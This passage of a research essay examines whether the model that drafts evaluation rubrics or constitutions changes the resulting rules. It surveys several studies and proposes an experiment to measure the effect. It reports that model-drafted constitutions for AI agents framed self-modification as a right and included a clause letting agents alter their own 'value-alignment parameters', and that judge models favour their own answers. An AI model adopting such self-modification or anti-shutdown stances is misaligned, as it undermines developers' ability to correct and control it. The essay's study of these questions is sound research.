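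The models differ more in the specialised criteria they add. For casual dialogue, when the prompt included examples, GPT-4o added creativity, humour and politeness, while Qwen added creativity, empathy and knowledge. Mixtral's additions included staying in character and working in an interesting fact. A developer who used these lists as training rewards might get a funnier chatbot from GPT-4o's list and a more sympathetic one from Qwen's. But without repeated drafts, we can't rule out that GPT-4o would have listed empathy on a second attempt.

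None of the 356 names refers to safety or harm, although the human criteria for chatbot replies include "safe" and "unsafe". This doesn't necessarily mean that the models disregard harm, since the prompts asked about quality and some of the models' descriptions may cover safety under another name. But the omission resembles the one in RubricBench. All five models made it, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed it.

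### Are models consistent with themselves?

Siro and colleagues conclude that each model is consistent with itself but differs from other models, and that each has its own "evaluation dialect". Most of their evidence concerns judging rather than drafting, so the differences may not show a drafter effect.

Siro and colleagues measured each model's consistency by having it score the same texts twice with its own criteria, once with sample scores in the prompt and once without. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.25 to 0.95, compared with an average of 0.76 for criteria written by people. The models were therefore no more consistent with their own criteria than with human ones. The test doesn't show whether a model would write the same criteria twice.

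To measure fragmentation, the researchers took criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama and had the other models apply them as judges. The table shows how well the judges agreed, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when they all give the same scores and around 0 when their scores are unrelated. The ranges cover the individual criteria in each rubric.

| Who wrote the criteria | Agreement on casual dialogue | Agreement on biomedical summaries |
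|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| People | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.31 |

On dialogue, models applied Llama's criteria at least as consistently as human-written ones. On biomedical summaries, they barely agreed whoever wrote the criteria, probably because those summaries are hard to judge. If each drafter used wording that other models couldn't interpret reliably, human criteria should have done clearly better on both tasks, but they did only slightly better, and only on the summaries.

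To find out whether the choice of drafter changes the verdicts, someone has to keep the judge fixed and swap the criteria.

### One judge with three drafters

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) includes a test of this kind, though for images. A judge model sees two generated images and picks the one that better fits the request, and its score is how often it agrees with people. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote rubrics for this task. Gemini then applied the rubrics from all three.

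| Who wrote the rubric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% |

The best and worst drafters are 1.7 points apart, while giving Gemini its own rubric instead of none adds 3.3 points. Even the small Qwen model's rubric produced about half of that gain. The researchers infer that a rubric's structure matters more than any bias the drafter and the judge share. That may be right, but Gemini, the judge, did best with its own rubric. With only one judge, we can't tell whether Gemini is the best drafter or just follows its own wording best.

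The smaller gaps could also be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Gemini scored 78.3% on this benchmark with its own rubric, in what appears to be the same set-up. That is 0.9 points lower than in the table, a difference as large as the gap between GPT-5's rubric and Gemini's.

More importantly, these drafters had little freedom. Each one saw pairs of images and had to explain why people preferred one image to the other. A second step checked whether the explanation led to the choice people had made. If it didn't, the model revised it up to five times, and the researchers discarded any explanation that still failed. A model then merged the rest into one rubric. This procedure steers every drafter towards the same human verdicts, so it isn't surprising that the rubrics performed similarly. A model that has to expand a principle like "respect people's autonomy" has no such verdicts to check its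 rules against.

### Why similar accuracy doesn't mean the same verdicts

Verdicts from the two rubrics can differ often even though their accuracy differs by only 1.7 points. Per 1,000 pairs of images, the judge gets 225 wrong with the Qwen rubric and 208 wrong with the Gemini rubric. Each pair has only two possible answers, so the verdicts differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They could therefore differ on as few as 17 pairs, if the errors overlap as much as possible, or as many as 433, if they don't overlap at all.

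If all 208 of the errors under Gemini's rubric are also errors under Qwen's, the verdicts differ on just 17 pairs. If the errors don't overlap at all, the verdicts differ on 225 + 208 = 433 pairs. In general, for two rubrics with accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to at least 1, the share of differing verdicts $D$ satisfies

$$|a-b| \;\le\; D \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-b)$$

which here gives a range from 1.7% to 43.3%. If the errors were statistically independent, the figure would be about 34%. The real one is probably well below that, since the same judge is likely to stumble on the same hard pairs, but the paper doesn't report it.

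With its own rubric, Gemini was right 92.2% of the time when it saw the images in one order and 64.4% when the researchers swapped them. The same formula shows that its verdict changed on at least 27.8% of the pairs, even though the rubric and the judge stayed the same. Anyone who counts disagreements between two drafts has to keep the order of the answers fixed, or much of the count will come from the change in order.

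Accuracy is even less informative when people are divided. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test questions are about medical treatment, that each offers a choice between an answer with doses and a referral to a doctor, and that people prefer the doses in 50 cases and the referral in the other 50. A judge following the disclosure rule always picks the doses and a judge following the referral rule always picks the referral, so each is right in 50 cases. If they agree on the other 900 questions, their accuracy is identical, even though they gave opposite verdicts on every medical question. Broad principles also tend to leave contested questions like these open.

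### Different principles from the same choices

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gives a real example of different texts with equal accuracy. The researchers reversed the drafting task by giving a model a record of which chatbot answers people preferred, from the PRISM dataset, and having it infer principles that would predict those preferences. They did this once with DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o-mini.

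The two sets of principles predicted new choices about equally well, but they had different themes. DeepSeek's principles were about showing understanding of the user's concern, paying attention to relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's were about inviting the user to say more, avoiding repetition and negative framing, and giving practical advice on things like maintenance or cash flow. The researchers conclude that such constitutions are "model-dependent artifacts" and shouldn't be treated as neutral explanations of what people want.

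These two runs were chosen because their accuracies matched, so they show that two models can reach the same accuracy with different themes, but not how often that happens. The comparison also doesn't separate the models' habits from chance, because a second run with DeepSeek might have produced a third set of themes. A principle about cash flow looks like something a model would pick up from a few conversations, which suggests that chance played some part. But the basic point holds, and it should apply more strongly to drafting from principles, where no recorded choices narrow the options.

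### What RubricHub means by "perspective bias"

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 110,000 rubrics for training models. Their paper, *RubricHub*, assumes that relying on a single drafter is a problem. It says that rubrics from one model "inherently suffer from *perspective bias*", meaning that each model has blind spots and preferences that make its standards too narrow and penalise good answers that look unusual. Their pipeline therefore collects drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and has a model merge them.

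To test the pipeline, they added its steps one at a time, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting rubrics, and measured the model's performance on two medical benchmarks.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With guidelines and a sample answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
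| With added criteria for top answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Adding other models raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.5 points. These gains are consistent with bias in single-model rubrics but don't show that it exists. Li and colleagues never compare a model trained on GPT-5.1's rubrics with one trained on Gemini's, so they don't measure how much the drafters differ. Merging several drafts by GPT-5.1 alone might have helped just as much, because one draft can include a criterion that another happened to miss. The merging step is also an extra round of editing, which could improve a rubric by itself.

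Other choices had larger effects. The guidelines added 2.9 points and the sample answer added 2.4. (The guidelines cover the form of a rubric, such as testing one thing per criterion, and don't express moral values.) Replacing a small grading model with a much larger one raised the HealthBench score from 60.3 to 66.2.

RubricHub provides good evidence that a rubric's content affects the model trained with it. When the researchers kept the medical questions from an existing dataset but replaced its rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. But they changed the whole method of writing the rubrics, so the result doesn't show that the choice of drafter caused the improvement. Perspective bias remains a reasonable assumption, and it would be fairly easy to test with the same pipeline.

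### Constitutions from six model families

Quality criteria are a mild test because hardly anyone objects to clarity. The largest comparison of moral and political rules is *Can AI agents make law?*, which covers 40 constitutions from six families of models. The researchers set up assemblies to write a constitution for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played all the characters, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions also included a hostile character called the Hegemon. The characters made proposals, debated them and voted on the clauses.

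The constitutions had a lot in common. All 40 banned "digital slavery", 38 had clauses on ending an agent's existence, and 35 had rules about consent to modification. In every model family, the clauses on self-modification presented it mainly as a right (41 of 49 overall). The researchers link much of this overlap to the wording of the task, so it is only partly evidence that the models have similar defaults.

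Outside this core, the families emphasized different themes. Z-AI's models gave half their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gave that theme 12%. The 40 constitutions contain 627 clauses, or about 16 each, so the difference is about eight clauses per constitution versus two. The gap on red lines and harm looks larger in percentages than it is in clauses, at roughly three clauses per constitution versus one. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mention humans. Gemini wrote 18 of them, Mistral wrote 9, and the other four families wrote 6 in total.

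Each family wrote several constitutions, which gives better evidence of a drafter effect than one draft per model could. The researchers describe each family's profile as reproducible, but they also report large differences between runs, so a single constitution may not be typical of the family that wrote it.

The themes a constitution emphasizes also don't fully show what it requires, because the researchers assigned each clause to only one theme. Every constitution bans digital slavery, but only 12 clauses carry that label, because the other clauses containing the ban fall under themes such as protection from termination. Two constitutions could therefore have quite different profiles and forbid the same things.

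They could also have the same profile and still conflict. One GPT-OSS clause gives agents the right to modify their "value-alignment parameters". Another clause in the collection prohibits self-modifying code that removes built-in ethical constraints. Both are about self-modification, but a developer would care which one ended up in the rulebook. The study doesn't count such conflicts.

The debate itself adds some noise. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, against about 15% for most of the others, apparently because its file came first alphabetically and so it always spoke first. The models also differed in how well they stayed in role. The Libertarian voted against 37% of provisions when Gemini played the part and against none when Elephant Alpha did. Z-AI's Hegemon opposed 94% of provisions, while Mistral's supported all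 of them. Some of the differences between model families may therefore come from how they handle a staged argument, though the Hegemon's presence had no detectable effect on the themes of the final texts. A developer who asks for a draft without staging a debate would avoid these complications.

Rights for AI agents also differ greatly from rules for an assistant. The models had no publicly endorsed principles to expand, so their own defaults could shape what they wrote more than a drafting model's defaults usually can.

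### Five versions of conservatism

*EigenBench* is closer to the real task because its drafters all started from the same contested principles. Five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) each expanded Russell Kirk's ten conservative principles into a constitution, using the same prompt. The researchers then measured how well the five models' own answers fit each version.

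For each question, a judge model reads two answers and decides which fits the constitution better. The models that wrote the answers never see the constitution. The method combines the decisions of all the judges, giving more weight to judges whose own answers score well, and converts each model's share of the total trust, $t_j$, into a rating like those in chess:

$$\text{rating}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$$

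where $N$ is the number of models.

The ratings hardly depended on which model had written the constitution. Across the five versions, no model's rating had a standard deviation of more than 16 points, which corresponds to a change of about 10% in its share of trust. The same five models' kindness ratings, by contrast, spanned 148 points. There was also no sign that a model rated higher under the constitution it had written.

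This result is the best available evidence against the idea that different models write materially different rulebooks. If Claude had made Kirk liberal and Grok had not, one might expect the ratings to change. The result also counts against a crude version of the leakage worry, in which a drafter's own politics override whatever text it starts from.

But ratings can miss differences between rules. Suppose one constitution's rule is to choose the answer that "upholds inherited custom" and another's is to choose the answer that "respects each person's freedom to follow custom". If a user asks whether to skip a family religious ceremony, the first rule might favour going and the second might favour letting the user decide. The researchers took most of their questions from r/AskReddit, a general discussion forum where few threads would involve that distinction. If one question in a hundred did,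 the ratings would barely change, even if the two rules favoured opposite answers on every such question.

The ratings may also understate the differences between the drafts, because a capable judge model has already learned what conservatism means and may rely on that whatever the exact wording of the criteria. An omission in one draft would then have little effect on the ratings, but it could still matter to a judge that applied the text literally. The researchers compared the ratings, not the texts, and each model wrote only one constitution.

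The result contrasts with Mittal's audit, in which four models rarely all wrote the same type of rule. The studies' different measures could explain this. Another plausible explanation is that Mittal asked the models for their own policies and gave them no principles, while Kirk's ten principles left the models less to decide. If so, the choice of drafting model should matter most when the source text is short and vague, such as "respect people's autonomy".

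Different models write quality criteria that share a common core but differ in their extras. In the one test that kept the judge fixed, changing the drafting model changed the judge's accuracy by a point or two. For moral and political rules, there is good evidence that different models' drafts have different emphases, but it is unclear whether these lead to materially different conduct. Nobody appears to have had one judge apply moral or political rulebooks from different models to the same cases and counted how often the verdicts changed. That count would also need to be compared with one for repeated drafts by a single model.

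## How to measure and reduce a drafting model's influence

A researcher could measure the drafter effect directly with an experiment that is fairly simple and probably cheap.

### An experiment to isolate the drafter effect

Suppose five models write ten rulebooks each and 30 people write one each, all from the same principles and instructions. A judge model then applies all 80 rulebooks to the same 500 test cases. Each case is a user's request and one possible answer, and the judge decides whether the answer complies with the rulebook. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, paid about half a cent each time their judge assessed a piece of code. At that price, the 40,000 verdicts would cost about $200. Long rulebooks would cost more.

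The cases should include questions that the principles leave open. For the question about tapering off antidepressants, one case could have an answer that gives a schedule, and another could have an answer that refers the user to a doctor. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether a model's rules lead to over-refusal. Everyday questions alone might miss the effect, as those in EigenBench may have.

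A single model's drafts can differ a lot. Gerek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks, using the same prompt each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the same piece of code changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as they did when the judge rescored the code with the same rubric. Yet all three sets of rubrics separated working code from broken code about equally well. Rules for contested moral questions might vary even more, since Gerek and colleagues asked only for requirements that any correct solution would meet.

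Repeated drafts can also show that two models don't differ reliably. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) sampled several rubrics from each of three Claude models and found a clear difference between one model and the other two, but not between those two.

The human drafts show how much rulebooks vary when no model is involved. If people disagree with each other more than the models do, the principles leave a lot open. The people have to write without AI, which is hard to ensure online. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected a small set of human answers for a different experiment but left them out because they suspected that models had written most of them.

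### Why every rulebook needs the same judge

If each model applied its own rulebook, differences between the judges would look like differences between the rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them. Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard, but they all applied the same rules, so all the disagreement came from the judges.

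Models also tend to favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins had twelve models judge their own and one another's answers against yes-or-no criteria. They compared how often a model passed answers that should have failed when the answers were its own and when they came from unrelated models. On programming problems, where software tests determine the right verdict, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own code as with unrelated models' code. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the mistake was rare, but clear criteria did not prevent the bias.

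On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. These figures use a panel of five models as the reference and adjust for each judge's general leniency. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, which are close to the subject of the two medical rules. But Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own health answers than other models'.

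These results concern a judge's own answers, not rules it has written. A judge used for every rulebook may favour its own answers equally under each, but this could still hide a drafter effect, because a judge that passes its own answers whatever the rules require will give them the same verdict under every rulebook. The judge should therefore be unrelated both to the drafters and to the models that wrote the test answers. Using several judges helps only partly, since a majority vote of five reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not remove it.

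The judge also has to follow the rules it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the criterion, so that an answer that had met it would now fail. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with Llama's. With such a judge, two opposite rulebooks could look nearly the same. The researcher can check for this by adding two artificial rulebooks, one with the disclosure rule and one with the referral rule. If the verdicts on the tapering answers don't reverse between the two, the experiment needs a better judge.

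Even a good judge reads rules in its own way, so the result might not hold with a different judge. The researcher can repeat the whole comparison with a second judge, as long as the two sets of verdicts stay separate.

### Subtracting the variation within each model

For two models A and B, let $D_{AB}$ be the share of cases on which the verdicts differ between a draft from A and a draft from B, averaged over all such pairs. Let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the same for two different drafts from A and two from B. The drafter effect is the disagreement between the models minus the average disagreement within them:

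$$E = D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, this has a simple meaning. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a case passes under a draft from A, and $p_B$ the probability under a draft from B. Two independent drafts, one from each model, lead to different verdicts with probability $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. Two drafts from A do so with probability $2p_A(1-p_A)$, and two from B with probability $2p_B(1-p_B)$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

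$$p_A + p_B - 2p_A p_B - p_A(1-p_A) - p_B(1-p_B) = (p_A - p_B)^2$$

so $E$ is the mean squared gap between the two models' pass rates across the cases. It is zero only if every case is equally likely to pass whichever model writes the rules.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Drafts compared | Cases with different verdicts |
|---|---|
| One from A, one from B | 17% |
| Two from A | 8% |
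| Two from B | 10% |

$$E = 0.17 - \frac{0.08 + 0.10}{2} = 0.08$$

Single drafts from models A and B lead to different verdicts on about 17% of cases. Having the same model write a second draft changes about 9% of verdicts on average, so more than half of the apparent effect of model choice is ordinary variation between drafts. A researcher with only one draft from each model would probably attribute the whole difference to the choice of model, and would probably find some difference even if A and B were the same model under two names.

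An effect of 0.08 can arise when two models' rules lead to opposite verdicts on 8% of cases and have equal pass rates on the rest, or when their pass rates differ by about 28 percentage points on every case (since $0.28^2 \approx 0.08$). The researcher should also publish the cases with the largest gaps in pass rate, so that a developer can tell which happened. If those cases are mostly medical questions, the developer knows to rewrite the rules that cover them.

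The subtraction also removes the judge's randomness, provided the judge runs separately for each draft. The researcher has to measure this randomness for every drafter, because some models may write rules that are harder to apply consistently. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), one judge applied 100 criteria from each of two drafters, repeating each criterion five times. Its verdict changed at least once for 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's criteria and 9% of those from the smaller Qwen3-32B.

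With few drafts, the estimate will be rough and can be negative. Adding test cases doesn't solve this, because all the verdicts from one rulebook share that draft's peculiarities. The margin of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole rulebooks rather than individual verdicts.

### Biases that the models share

The drafter effect can be zero even when the rules aren't what the public wanted. Suppose every draft from both models contains the referral rule. The answer with the tapering schedule then fails every time, so the measured effect on that case is zero. If 60% of the people who endorsed the principles think the answer respects those principles, all the rulebooks are wrong by the majority's standard, and comparing the models with each other can't reveal it.

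The researcher therefore must also collect the endorsers' verdicts on the cases. The same formula works if $p_B$ is replaced with the share of endorsers who would pass the answer. In this example the squared gap is $(0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.36$. If the endorsers split evenly, a rulebook that always gives the same verdict has a squared gap of 0.25, whether that verdict is pass or fail. In that case the principle may not settle the question.

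Shared biases are a realistic concern, because different models often write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They used a text-matching model to score how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 is an identical meaning. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

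Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results and found the evidence weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score much higher even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the range for answers from different models. Some of the effect remains, since scores above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among pairs with different ideas.

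They also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have used the same metaphor since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human comparison, so we can't tell whether the models are more alike than people would be.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) does have one, for a task closer to drafting. People and models judged short moral scenarios and chose the principles behind their judgments from a list of ten, including harm, justice and freedom. The table shows the average overlap between two sets of choices. Overlap is the number of principles the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

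| Who is compared | Whether an action is wrong | Whether an excuse is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Two of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The three leading models agreed with each other about moral grounds much more than people did, although they come from different companies. (The last row also includes four smaller open models.) A model's reasons differed from a person's only slightly more than two people's reasons differed from each other, so the models' views were not especially strange. The study had only five annotators, and choosing from a list is easier than writing rules. But if this pattern holds for drafting, rulebooks from these three models would agree with each other more than rulebooks from three people, and a developer could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that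 the rules are right.

### Combining models

Merging drafts from several models, as RubricHub does, should reduce the influence of any one of them. If the merged draft keeps every clause, it includes what any one model omitted. Keeping only the clauses found in most drafts removes one model's peculiarities, but neither method removes a default that all the models share.

Evidence from questions with known answers suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This overlap may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

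In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A vote might still be safer than picking a model at random, because a developer can't always tell in advance which one is best. But a rule that only one model thought of would lose the vote even if the public wanted it.

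Merging is also a drafting task. If a model decides which clauses are duplicates and how to reconcile those that conflict, its own defaults influence the rules again.

### Assigning roles to the drafter

A developer can also have one model draft from several points of view. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, had a model write criteria as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, then pooled the lists. They removed only exact duplicates because they worried that a model asked to merge the lists would introduce its own biases.

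Researchers tested whether the criteria led a judge to the better answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that served as both drafter and judge, they also checked whether the gain came from the roles or just from having more criteria.

| How the model drafted | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draft | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Five ordinary drafts, pooled | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| The educator role alone | 37.8% | 44.8% |
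| Five roles, pooled | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Five roles beat five ordinary drafts by 7 to 10 points, so the variety of perspectives seems to matter. In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The ordinary criteria require the answer to list them all, while the criteria from the five roles require it to acknowledge that this isn't practical and to set a narrower scope. Models left out this kind of criterion in RubricBench.

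These gains are in predicting which answer is better, so they don't show that the rules are closer to a set of public principles. One model also plays every role, and its defaults can persist through all of them. In *Can AI agents make law?*, a single model played the whole assembly, and the constitutions had different emphases depending on the model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list of roles is also a limitation. The list has no patient or parent, and adding someone from a particular country might produce a stereotype, as cultural prompting sometimes does. Pooling can also leave contradictions in place. If the user role wrote the disclosure rule and the domain expert wrote the referral rule, both would be in the rulebook.

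### Starting from what people wrote

In RubricBench, human-written criteria made a much larger difference than any change in how the models drafted. Experts can't write criteria for everything, but a model can start from a shorter human-written explanation of what people want and why.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) uses people's reasons in this way and shows that knowing which answer someone preferred isn't enough to infer a principle. In one case, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask what this means. A model that saw only the preference might infer that people like more detail, since the preferred answer was longer, but the annotator had objected to the other answer's tone, which seemed dismissive. A drafting model that is given the reason has fewer gaps to fill from its own defaults.

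Their method uses GPT models to turn both such reasons and survey answers about how AI should behave in general into principles. It then groups similar principles and summarises the most typical ones in each group. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from preferences alone, both for themselves and for wide use. They also considered it more coherent and more pluralistic. But the method adds both the reasons and the survey answers, so the overall preference doesn't show how much each contributed.

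A model still does the rewording and summarising, and a summary that covers only the five statements nearest the centre of a group can leave out an unusual concern. The human material can also be slanted. Bell and colleagues point out that people comparing ordinary chatbot answers rarely mention safety, because the models already behave safely in most of those conversations. A rulebook based only on such comments would barely cover dangerous requests.

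### Marking what the principles don't settle

The drafter could also leave unresolved questions open and label them as such. *Living constitutions* proposes labelling each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious objection. A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, each with a record of who supports it and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter to whoever interprets or deploys the system, for instance because the law differs between countries.

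A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides groups rather than just individuals. The same people should draft both the main wording and the minority wording, because otherwise the minority wording may be written less well. For the autonomy principle, either the disclosure rule or the referral rule could be the main wording, with the other as the minority wording.

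The experiment described above would help find these clauses. If a case passes under half of a model's drafts and fails under the rest, the principle probably doesn't determine the outcome. He and colleagues' method offers another signal, since a rule that several judges disagree about is likely to be ambiguous. Neither method will identify a question that all the models answer the same way, so the endorsers' verdicts are needed here too.

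He et al. instead use disagreement to guide revision, having a model rewrite an ambiguous rule until a judge reaches the same verdict under 12 approaches to interpretation, some strict and some broad. This makes judgments more consistent, which is useful if the rule was just badly worded. But if the rule was vague because its endorsers never agreed on anything more specific, the model's rewrite settles the question for them, and the clear new wording hides their lack of agreement.

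Marking a clause as contested doesn't determine what an assistant should do when the clause applies. *Living constitutions* suggests that the assistant could present both positions, follow the main wording by default or defer to a person, and leaves the choice to those who train and deploy the system. They have to choose, because a user who asks about tapering will get one of these responses, but the labels at least make it clear to them that there is a choice.

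### Recording who drafted each clause

*Living constitutions* also recommends that every statement be traceable to its source and its authors. For rules drafted by a model, the record also needs technical details. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes software that stores each of a model's answers with the date, the prompt, the inputs and the model used, so that others can audit or replay it. In one of the paper's designs, a model drafts rules, the software checks them, and a person decides whether to adopt them.

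An entry for the referral rule might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Do not give doses or recommend options; refer the person to a clinician |
| Principle | Respect people's autonomy |
| Drafted by | Model A, with the date, the full prompt and any sample rules |
| How often it appears | 9 of model A's 10 drafts, 2 of model B's 10, 6 of 30 people's |
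| Status | Contested, with the disclosure rule as the alternative |
| Adopted by | The reviewer's name and reasons |

The frequencies are the most informative part because they show that the clause reflects model A's default, which most people and the other model did not share. If someone later finds that model A is too cautious about medicine, the developer can look up every clause it drafted on that subject and review them together.

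Handschuh and colleagues' software returns the stored answer whenever it receives an identical request, unless someone asks for a new one. A researcher who forgot to ask for new answers would collect ten copies of one draft and wrongly conclude that the model's drafts never vary.

A record doesn't change the rule, and it can mislead if it contains only the reviewer's name. A person who approves a reasonable-looking clause may never have seen an alternative, so the record should list the other wordings the reviewer considered.
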